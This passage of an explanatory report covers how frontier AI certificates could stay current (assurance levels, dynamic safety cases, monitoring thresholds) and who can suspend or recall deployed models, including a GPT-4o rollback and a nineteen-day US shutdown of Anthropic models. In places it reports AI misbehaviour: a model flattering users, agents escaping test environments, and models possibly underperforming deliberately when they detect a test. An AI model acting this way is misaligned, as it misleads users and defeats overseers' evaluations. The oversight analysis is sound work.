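"Review" means a person confirms the evidence still holds. Evidence marked "retest" can support the existing approval until a stated deadline, but it can't support any new decision. When evidence becomes invalid, the claim that relied on it becomes unresolved again.

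When Heron's developer loosened the cyber classifier in May, for example, the tests of Heron's safeguards would have needed repeating, because the classifier is critical to them. The tests of the bare weights would have remained valid, because they don't depend on the classifier. Evidence with no dependencies listed in the register needs a retest after any change bigger than a patch, which should discourage developers from leaving dependencies out.

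Srivastava, an independent researcher, demonstrates the method on an invented customer-service agent and says nobody has validated any of it empirically. The table is still more useful than a general promise to review material changes, because a developer and a certifier could agree on its entries beforehand, as with a change plan for a medical device.

### What continuous checking costs

How current a certificate can be depends on how closely auditors can watch the developer. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), and at each higher level auditors see more and take less on trust. The costs are the paper's loose estimates, and the last column shows when Brundage and colleagues, as of January 2026, thought each level would be feasible.

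| Level | Length of audit | Monitoring | Rough cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | None specified | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2 | Months at least | Some, including checks that the tested model is the deployed one | About $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Automated monitoring of behaviour, deployments and computing | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
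| AAL-4 | Continuous | Monitoring of every system that affects risk, designed to detect deception | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The dates for the top two levels assumed that significant investment would begin soon.

Certificates that degrade automatically first appear at AAL-3. An AAL-1 auditor might report only that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks, a kind of conclusion the paper describes as having "a short half-life". A developer could repeat the audit every quarter, but four audits would cost $1.2–2.4 million a year for a single system, not much less than continuous oversight of the whole company. Quarterly audits would also miss whatever happened between them.

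The date for AAL-2 has passed, and no published audit appears to carry that label. Brundage explains in *The Launch of AVERI* that AVERI, the institute behind much of the proposal, planned some pilot audits but doesn't mainly aim to be an auditor.

AVERI took part in a test that removes one obstacle to frequent checks. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes how outside evaluators ran confidential questions on one of Google's smaller Gemini models, inside a secure computing environment that hid the questions from Google and the model's weights from the evaluators. A certifier could therefore reuse questions without worrying that the developer had trained the model on them. But the environment ran on Google's cloud, so outsiders still had to trust Google to some extent. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*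 (2026), AVERI gave Google its results confidentially and published no safety score.

In September 2026, AI companies pledged to host "embedded" evaluators, who would have much the same access to internal systems and staff as employees do. This could bring assurance closer to AAL-3. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that these evaluators work continuously and publish detailed reports at least quarterly. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that they try to verify or falsify the developer's specific safety claims, which a live certificate also requires.

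Permanent evaluators are expensive for both sides, and they may grow too close to the people they assess. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests that colleagues who don't work at the developer should periodically review the evaluators' findings, which fits the evidence on returning factory inspectors. In October, OpenAI was still finalising contracts with its assessors, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

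### Dynamic safety cases

When a condition fails, somebody has to know which claims depended on it. A safety case records these dependencies, and engineers keep a dynamic safety case updated with evidence from use. The idea is older than frontier AI. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) cites earlier work on self-driving systems that contrasts the "world as imagined", on which engineers base the first safety case, with the "world as observed" once the system is running.

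UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show when a particular claim in the safety case may be false. Suppose one claim is that a driverless car notices a pedestrian too late no more than once in 100,000 encounters. The indicator is the rate of late sightings. If it reaches one in 20,000, the claim has failed, even if the car hasn't hit anybody. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (2026) also describes "dynamic assurance cases", in which software evaluates such properties continuously while the vehicle operates.

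*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan et al., December 2024) extends this approach to general-purpose models and combines performance indicators with checkable arguments. In a checkable argument, engineers link the claims, evidence and assumptions in a form that software can process. When one part changes, the software can list every claim that depends on it.

Two years later, nobody appears to have published a trial of a dynamic safety case on a deployed frontier model. The closest is an outside review of Google DeepMind's argument that its models are incapable of scheming (covertly working against their developers). *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found that the safety case described the models and the tests but never defined the system that Google would deploy. Without that definition, a change in deployment can't invalidate the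 safety case. The review recommends that every such case state the version, context and capability limits within which it holds, and what would trigger a reassessment.

Google's policy is also vague about updates, allowing the company to revise its safety cases "if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) asks for more detail on what would make an update necessary. Evidence is thin in neighbouring fields too. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that learn to predict their surroundings, found little direct evidence on automatically recertifying systems that developers update continuously.

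### One claim and its three conditions

Suppose Heron's certificate states that Heron, as customers use it, gives no serious help with a cyberattack. The argument is that the safeguards stop nearly all harmful requests, and the few that get through matter little because Heron can't carry out a whole attack by itself. The evidence for this all comes from one configuration, so the argument also assumes that customers still get that configuration. The numbers below are invented.

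| Assumption | Indicator | Threshold | If Heron crosses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers get the tested configuration | Hourly comparison of fingerprints and settings | Any mismatch outside agreed limits | The certifier flags the claim until the developer restores the settings or the new ones pass a retest |
| Safeguards stop nearly all cyberattack requests | Share of 300 secret requests, sent each week from ordinary accounts, that get useful help | True share could plausibly exceed 3% | The certifier repeats the test that day and downgrades the claim if Heron fails again |
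| Heron can't carry out a whole attack | Simulated attacks with safeguards off, every three months and after any advance in technique | Heron completes an attack that it failed in January | The claim lapses until a full reassessment |

The second threshold applies to how high the true share could be, because a small test can make a system look better than it is. In Srivastava's invented example, testers try 25 times to make the customer-service agent issue an improper refund, and fail every time. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is still 13.7%, and after 60 failed attempts it is 6%. With Heron's 300 requests, the upper end is 2.9% after three successes and 3.4% after four, so the fourth success crosses the threshold.

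Weekly testing also produces false alarms. If the true share is a harmless 0.5%, at least four requests will still succeed in about 7% of weeks, which means three or four false alarms a year. Requiring Heron to fail a second test with 300 fresh requests cuts that to one every four or five years. If a jailbreak raised the true share to 5%, Heron would almost certainly fail both tests, so the second test adds a few hours but reduces protection very little.

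The certifier also has to control changes to the test. Facchini advises organisations to record the prompts and scoring rules as carefully as the model version, so that nobody mistakes a change in the measurement for a change in the model. When the certifier adds new attacks to Heron's weekly test, it should report them separately from the old ones.

A list of thresholds also needs the argument that connects them. Allowing up to 3% of harmful requests through is tolerable only while Heron can't carry out a whole attack. If it learns to, an attacker who tries 50 wordings may need only one to work, so the second threshold has to become much stricter. In a checkable argument, the failure of the third assumption would also trigger a review of the second.

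### What the indicators would miss

Indicators cover only the failures somebody thought of. The weekly test, for example, would miss July's jailbreak until someone added it. Under Srivastava's rule, silence from something nobody monitors counts as unresolved, never as evidence of safety. The rule is honest, but it doesn't help anyone find the problem. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to keep doing loosely structured red-teaming, in which testers attack the model however they like, because standard tests miss new weaknesses. For the same reason, a live certificate should also keep an ordinary expiry date.

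A bad indicator can miss even a problem that everyone foresaw. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) found that a single well-chosen threshold on an indirect signal is a simple and effective way to monitor a model's answers, but the quality of the signal limits how well the monitor works. A count of classifier alarms would be a poor signal, since an effective jailbreak lowers the count.

The developer also controls much of the data. Heron's certifier can send its own test requests, but it relies on the developer for the hourly fingerprints. At AAL-2, auditors would compare statistical patterns in the answers of the tested and deployed models, which is harder to fake than a reported fingerprint. AAL-4 adds logs that reveal tampering, checks on the hardware and rewards for whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues would also have auditors draw adverse inferences if a company withholds access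 without a good reason. Auditors could do this now, but most of the other AAL-4 measures are not yet available.

Embedded evaluators could inspect the developer's records directly, provided they are independent. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which would bar evaluators that are owned by AI companies, do other significant business with them or accept payment that depends on their findings.

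Evaluators also need employees to speak freely. CNBC reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. One wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties, which OpenAI disputed. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, an engineer afraid to talk to an auditor is unlikely to mention that a monitor has stopped working.

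Somebody also has to check the monitors, and perhaps someone else has to check that person's work. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) notes this risk of an "infinite regress" in automated auditing. Drills are a practical place to stop adding layers of checks. The certifier plants a fault and sees whether anyone responds in time. A few drills prove little, however, because ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as 69%.

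The model may also behave differently in a test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this "evaluation awareness" among the main limits of testing a finished model from outside. Heron's simulated attacks are the most vulnerable to this of the three indicators, because a model that can tell a simulation from a real network might deliberately do badly. AAL-2 auditors would use their access to the model's internal workings to look for such underperformance.

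No one claims to have solved the problem of making test results informative outside the specific settings of a test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that this is "very difficult" (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). A certifier could at least compare Heron's test results with logs of its work for real customers, and treat a large difference as a failed condition of the certificate.

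Finally, a live certificate needs a definition of material change, which the field still lacks. Brundage and colleagues propose investing in monitoring and building a consensus, but that doesn't help someone writing a certificate this year. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that current rules let the company decide whether a change is material, so a long series of changes may never prompt a reassessment if each looks immaterial. Suppose Heron's developer releases an update every month, and each one raises the share of harmful requests that get through by 0.25 percentage points. Within a year that share would rise from 0.5% to 3.5%, even though no single update looks important.

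Srivastava admits that the register's table doesn't account for many small changes adding up, and recommends a separate limit on their total. It would be simpler to compare every new version with the one the certifier originally assessed, instead of with last month's. A material change could then be any change that takes an indicator past its threshold. This works for the 300 requests, which are quick enough to run before every release, but for a test that takes an expert two weeks, somebody would still have to judge from a description of the update whether to repeat it.

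## Who can suspend, restrict, recall or roll back a deployed model?

A certifier can suspend a certificate, but only someone who controls the computers a model runs on, or a government that can give that person orders, can stop the model. Developers can switch off a hosted model within hours. In August 2026, the European Commission gained enforceable powers to have models restricted, withdrawn or recalled, but it does not appear to have used them. The United States has no law written for this purpose, but in June 2026 its government used export controls to force a nineteen-day shutdown of Anthropic's newest models.

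### What each remedy does

The effect of a remedy depends mostly on who holds the model's weights.

| Remedy | Hosted by the developer | Running in a customer's cloud | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction: fewer users or uses | The developer changes the settings | The customer or cloud company has to apply the change | Anyone can undo it |
| Suspension: a temporary halt | The developer stops answering requests | The cloud company has to act, or the software needs a built-in licence check | Only law-abiding users stop |
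| Withdrawal: no further supply | Ends all use, since users have no copy | Prevents new installations, but old ones keep running | Removes the official download |
| Recall: also retrieves or disables existing copies | Adds nothing to withdrawal | Somebody has to find and disable each copy | Practically impossible |
| Rollback: a return to an earlier version | The developer switches everyone over | Each customer has to install the earlier version | Users can ignore it |

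The middle column covers a wide range of arrangements. A bank may use a model through a large cloud company that can cut off access centrally, or it may run a copy on machines with no outside connection. To stop an offline copy, the developer would have to ask the bank to switch it off and trust the bank's word that it had. A certificate for such a copy should name the person who can switch it off and specify how quickly they can do so.

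The EU AI Act defines the recall of an AI system as any measure "aiming" to get it returned, taken out of service or disabled. For downloaded weights, a developer could arguably meet this definition by deleting its own download page and asking everyone else to delete their copies. Model-sharing sites could also remove the file and cloud companies could refuse to run it, which would make the model less convenient to use. None of these steps would stop a criminal who already had a copy from using it.

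A developer could offer the model only as a hosted service for the first few months, before making the weights public. This would give outsiders more time to test the model while the developer can still withdraw it. Testing would not catch everything, but a finding like the one in Heron in October would matter much less if it came while the developer still held the only copy of the weights.

### Rolling back GPT-4o

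On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter its users. According to the company, the new version also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April to reduce the problem quickly. The next day it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

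Nobody ordered OpenAI to roll back the model. Before the release, some of its expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the standard tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good. OpenAI had no test specifically for flattery, so the decision to roll back depended on what people noticed after the release.

This rollback was easy because the previous version had been serving the same users until that week, so OpenAI knew it worked, and customers had had only a few days to get used to the new one. A rollback after six months would be much harder. By then the developer may be using the old version's servers for another model, and customers may have built software around features that the old version lacks.

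The older version also has to be safe by current standards. Suppose Heron's developer fixes July's jailbreak by training the model to refuse it, then finds a serious fault in September and goes back to the January weights. The rollback would remove the fault but bring back the jailbreak. If the July fix is in a separate classifier, the developer can restore the old weights and keep the new classifier in front of them. A certifier could therefore ask for a reserve version, already running on a few servers, and include it in the weekly tests. Running and testing the reserve would cost money, but an untested one may be no safer than the model it replaces.

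### Europe's power over models

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission "request" that a developer comply with certain duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that ignores the request up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93* oddly sets a stricter condition for requesting risk reduction than for requesting withdrawal or recall. The Commission can request risk reduction only after its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk across the EU, whereas withdrawal or recall need only be "necessary and appropriate".

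The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the developer beforehand. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter. This would suit a case like Heron's July jailbreak, where the developer could commit to a tighter classifier by a set date.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) also provides a faster route. When there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, the Commission can take urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. It needs only a prima facie finding that the developer has broken the Act, meaning that the evidence points that way at first sight. If a developer had followed every rule and the model still turned out to be dangerous, the Commission would first have to argue that failing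 to control the danger was itself a breach. The provision sets no time limit on interim measures.

The same regulation gives the Commission good tools for checking a developer's claims. The Commission can demand access to a model's weights and hosting infrastructure, up to the level the developer's own employees have, and can require the developer to turn off logs that would reveal what the evaluators are testing. It can also reopen a case it closed without a fine if the model's systemic risks change significantly, which is a kind of event-triggered review of regulatory decisions. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* gives 10 August 2026 as the date the regulation entered into force.

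Developers have some protection against a hasty order. A recital of the Act, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives them the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's market surveillance regulation. Under that article, an authority must state its exact grounds and explain how to appeal. It must normally give the company at least ten working days to respond, but in an emergency it can act first and hear the company afterwards.

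So far the Commission has sent formal requests for information. The AI Office issued the first on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set of requests covered safety, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. In September, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that the Commission said it could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases, and that it was building its own secure facilities for testing them.

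On 6 November, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped their test environments. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had filed incident reports but that Brussels still lacked an overall picture. Brussels had learned of some cases from the press. Virkkunen added that the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. Without an overall picture, a regulator can't easily judge which model to restrict.

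It is also unclear whether the Act reaches a model that a developer is still testing. A Commission official told reporters that the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply if the model gets out and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face attack. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* predicts that this broad reading will lead to legal disputes. For a certificate, the more important limit is geographical, because an order under Article 93 concerns the EU market. A developer could comply by blocking European users and serving everybody else.

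National authorities in the EU can restrict, prohibit, recall or withdraw a high-risk AI system built on a model if the system's provider doesn't correct formal failings, such as missing technical documents, according to the summary in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 83*. If a Spanish company built a hiring tool on Heron, the Spanish authority could take the tool off the market without restricting Heron. These powers will mostly matter later, because the rules for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027 or August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). When the same company makes both the model and the system, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, Mondaq reports that the AI Office oversees both.

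### The limits of state law

American states have much weaker powers. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation of SB 53, but the law doesn't let any official order a developer to take a model offline. An attorney general could perhaps ask a court for an injunction under general consumer-protection law. That would require evidence of an unlawful or unfair practice, and a developer whose model has an undiscovered weakness may not have engaged in one.

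Governor Newsom's Executive Order N-9-26 addresses a verified shutdown mechanism, and California's Government Operations Agency has recommended letting state officials halt a model in an emergency. A governor can direct state agencies by executive order, but imposing these measures on private developers would require a new law.

The word "verified" is important in the proposal because an official who orders a shutdown needs to know that it will work, even though every developer of a hosted model can presumably turn it off somehow. The simplest verification would be a drill in which an outsider watches the developer disable the model in one region, then checks that the app, the API and the cloud companies' versions have all stopped responding there. The outsider should also check that agents in the middle of a task have stopped, because an agent running on a customer's machine might keep following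 its last instructions. The shutdown mechanism would also need protection from hackers, who could use it to cut off hospitals' access to the model.

A state would also struggle to confine an order to its own residents. People can easily disguise their location online, so a developer might have to choose between leaving some Californians connected and shutting down the model everywhere. Other states would probably object to a complete shutdown. Congress may also yet prevent states from giving such orders. The federal government faced a similar problem in June, when it had to separate users by nationality.

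### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for use in defending computer systems.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June | The Commerce Department requires a licence for any foreign national to use either model; Anthropic disables both for everyone |
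| 15 June | Anthropic's technical staff meet officials |
| 18 June | Members of Congress send the department 12 questions |
| 23 June | A customer sues the government |
| 26 June | The department lets named organisations use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to the public |

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the order in a letter. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, quotes it as applying "until further notice" to any foreign person "wherever located". The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The restrictions covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, some of whom might have helped fix the problem. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it shut out Americans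 too.

The restriction didn't match the reported danger very well, because a jailbreak that helps people break into computers helps an American criminal as much as a foreign one. A restriction based on nationality would make more sense if the main worry was foreign intelligence services. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites media reports that officials were concerned about unauthorised Chinese access as well as a warning from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy.

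### Two accounts of the same jailbreak

The government's fullest public explanation came from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Sacks said that a highly credible partner of both the government and Anthropic had demonstrated a jailbreak that enabled a working cyber weapon. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or take down the model, and imposed the export controls as a last resort after Anthropic refused.

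Anthropic, the other party to the dispute, gave a very different account in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially asked the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the flaws were minor and already known, and argued that recalling models over such findings would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

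Anthropic's later tests, in which weaker models matched everything in Amazon's report, are good evidence for its side. However, the tests covered only the results in that report, and the government needed to know what else the same technique could get out of Fable 5. Anthropic says that the technique exposed none of the model's unique abilities, but nobody appears to have published an independent test of that claim.

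The testing that did take place is hard to assess. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told Congress in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call, according to S&P Global (2026). Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the department. Yet Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, an essay by a former White House staffer, says CAISI's staff had reportedly been under orders to stop work for much of this period.

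CAISI eventually tested both the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If they thought so of the old safeguards, it is hard to see why Fable 5 had to stay offline until the end of June. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's account of the government's view, because the administration had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*).

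The new classifier blocks the reported technique over 99% of the time, but if exactly 1% of attempts got through at random, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker, which matters more than the block rate. When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic tells the user and sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This small rollback affects only that request and makes the extra false positives less of a burden.

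### Was the order legal?

Lawyers disagreed about whether Commerce had the power to do this. The department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence to export something. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department regularly sends such letters about computer chips bound for China, but that none had been this broad.

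The central question is whether using a model counts as exporting it. A user in Toronto who asks Fable 5 a question receives an answer, but the weights stay on the servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this probably isn't a "release" of the technology, since the user sees neither the weights nor the source code. Commerce might reply that rivals can send a model huge numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers. But the essay points out that people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules on releases inside the United States don't cover finished programs.

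Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that three of the bureau's published opinions treat remote use of software as outside export controls. Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government and finds the legal framework plausible, partly because a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they help somebody build a cyber weapon. But he thinks a ban on all foreign access would be justified only if Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate, which was the fact in dispute.

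A court could have settled whether the order was legal. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to cancel it. In its complaint, quoted in MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), the company called Fable 5 "integral to building and operating its platform". But Legion filed the case 11 days after the shutdown, and the controls ended a week later. No ruling on the order's legality appears to have followed, and a legal challenge that takes months is little use against an order this short.

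### Who lost what

Legion's problem was that it depended on a model it couldn't replace overnight. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so customers could move to Opus 4.8, but they had no warning or time to test it. A law firm might manage with a weaker model for three weeks, but a hospital that had tested only Fable 5 on its patient records would have had to choose between using an untested model and going back to manual work.

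The order was intended to prevent cyberattacks, but it also took a tool away from defenders, because security teams lost Mythos 5 altogether. Commerce corrected this first. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the letter of 26 June let listed organisations use Mythos 5 but left Fable 5 blocked. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but the government knew who would be using it, which is itself a safeguard.

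The government's role in selecting users drew a different objection. OpenAI had limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers", CNA reports. De Mooy points out that about 100 organisations had access under the government's informal process, but nobody had published the selection criteria. A small security firm could therefore lose business to a competitor that had access, without learning why.

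Taking a model offline also costs its developer money. Hyperdimensional argues that a company recovers much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up, so each week offline is expensive. That is a fair reason for a government to decide quickly, but not for it to leave a dangerous model running.

### Acting fast on weak evidence

There is a reasonable case for what Commerce did. Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* explains the conservative approach of stopping the export first and settling the technical merits later. An official who waits for proof may still be waiting when an attack happens. The FAA's delay over the 737 MAX showed the danger of waiting.

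However, keeping a model suspended requires different evidence from suspending it in the first place. Officials can repeat the earlier test for acting on a report (p × H > c) every day, using daily figures for the harm H and the cost c.

Suppose H is $50 million and c is $4 million. If officials first give the report a 20% chance of being right, the expected harm is $10 million a day, so they should suspend the model. After three days, independent testers find that free models can do the same things, and the chance falls to 2%. The expected harm is now $1 million a day, so officials should restore access. Keeping the model offline for another 16 days would cost $64 million and prevent an expected $16 million of harm.

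The figures are invented, and nobody can estimate H well for a serious cyberattack. But they show why a suspension based on thin evidence can be justified at first and stop being justified within days. Such a suspension is defensible if somebody uses the time to find out more. In Fable 5's case, an outside team could have tried the jailbreak on harder tasks, and a success would have given the government a much stronger reason to continue the suspension.

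### What a good order would contain

In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick for most of what was missing: what evidence the department had, whether other models could do the same, whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem, and what would end the restriction. The four included Jay Obernolte, who introduced the FRONTIER Act, and Ted Lieu, who is behind the AI Kill Switch Act. A law that answered these questions in advance would give officials a clearer power than Commerce had in June.

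The procedure for restricting a deployed model should begin with a published test. The test could let an authority act when it has credible evidence that a model, as people actually use it, helps with a listed severe harm more than freely available tools do. This is close to the capability-gain criterion for scoring jailbreaks. The authority would have to apply the test to every model with similar abilities. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models, and that the defence secretary, whose department was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, celebrated the order. Outsiders therefore could not be sure that the order was entirely about security, even if it was.

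As with jailbreak scores, comparing hosted models with free tools will excuse more of them as open models improve. That is reasonable here because suspending a hosted model prevents little harm if people can get the same help from an open model that no one can recall.

The authority should also have to choose the mildest measure that would work. For a jailbreak of Heron's cyber safeguards, it would have several options before a complete shutdown:

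| Measure | What users lose | When it is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Block the known technique | Some harmless requests | The jailbreak is narrow and a fix is ready |
| Send all cybersecurity requests to an older model | Quality in one subject | The jailbreak keeps changing its wording |
| Allow cybersecurity requests only from verified users | Anonymity, and access for some small firms | Defenders need the newest model |
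| Suspend the model for everyone | Everything | The jailbreak works across many dangerous subjects and nobody can contain it |

If a certificate made separate claims about cyberattacks and biological weapons, suspending one claim would show which uses need restricting. The developer could agree at certification which measure follows if each claim fails, so that nobody has to devise a response at short notice.

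Every emergency order needs an end date, for the same reason that a certificate does. De Mooy proposes a maximum length for government reviews before release, after which the developer can go ahead unless officials invoke a defined legal power and state their reasons. For a model already in use, an order might last three days, and 14 more if an independent test supported it. Any longer restriction would require a full decision with a hearing. The authority could miss a real danger if its testers were slow, so it should be able to ask a judge for a short extension.

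The order should also give reasons. If the reasons describe a working attack, officials could tell the public only the model and the kind of harm, give the developer the full details, and let a judge or reviewer with security clearance see everything. De Mooy also wants appeals to go to a different authority from the one that gave the order. Shutting the model down before hearing the appeal, as California's agency proposes, is acceptable if the hearing comes within days.

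Finally, the order should say what the developer must do to get the model back. For example, Heron could return once an outside team had tried the jailbreak and 50 variations of it without getting useful help, and the developer had added those attacks to its weekly tests. In his second letter, in June, Lutnick credited Anthropic with "significant progress", but Axios reports that it wasn't clear exactly how the company had addressed the concerns. He also reserved the right to change the restrictions again. Other developers would have learned very little from the letter about how to avoid the same treatment.

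Customers can't rely on any of this happening quickly. A hospital that uses Heron should test a second model from a different company before it needs one, because a suspension of the developer's processes could affect all of that developer's models at once. A certifier could ask developers to warn customers which uses a partial suspension would affect, and to let them practise the switch for an hour.
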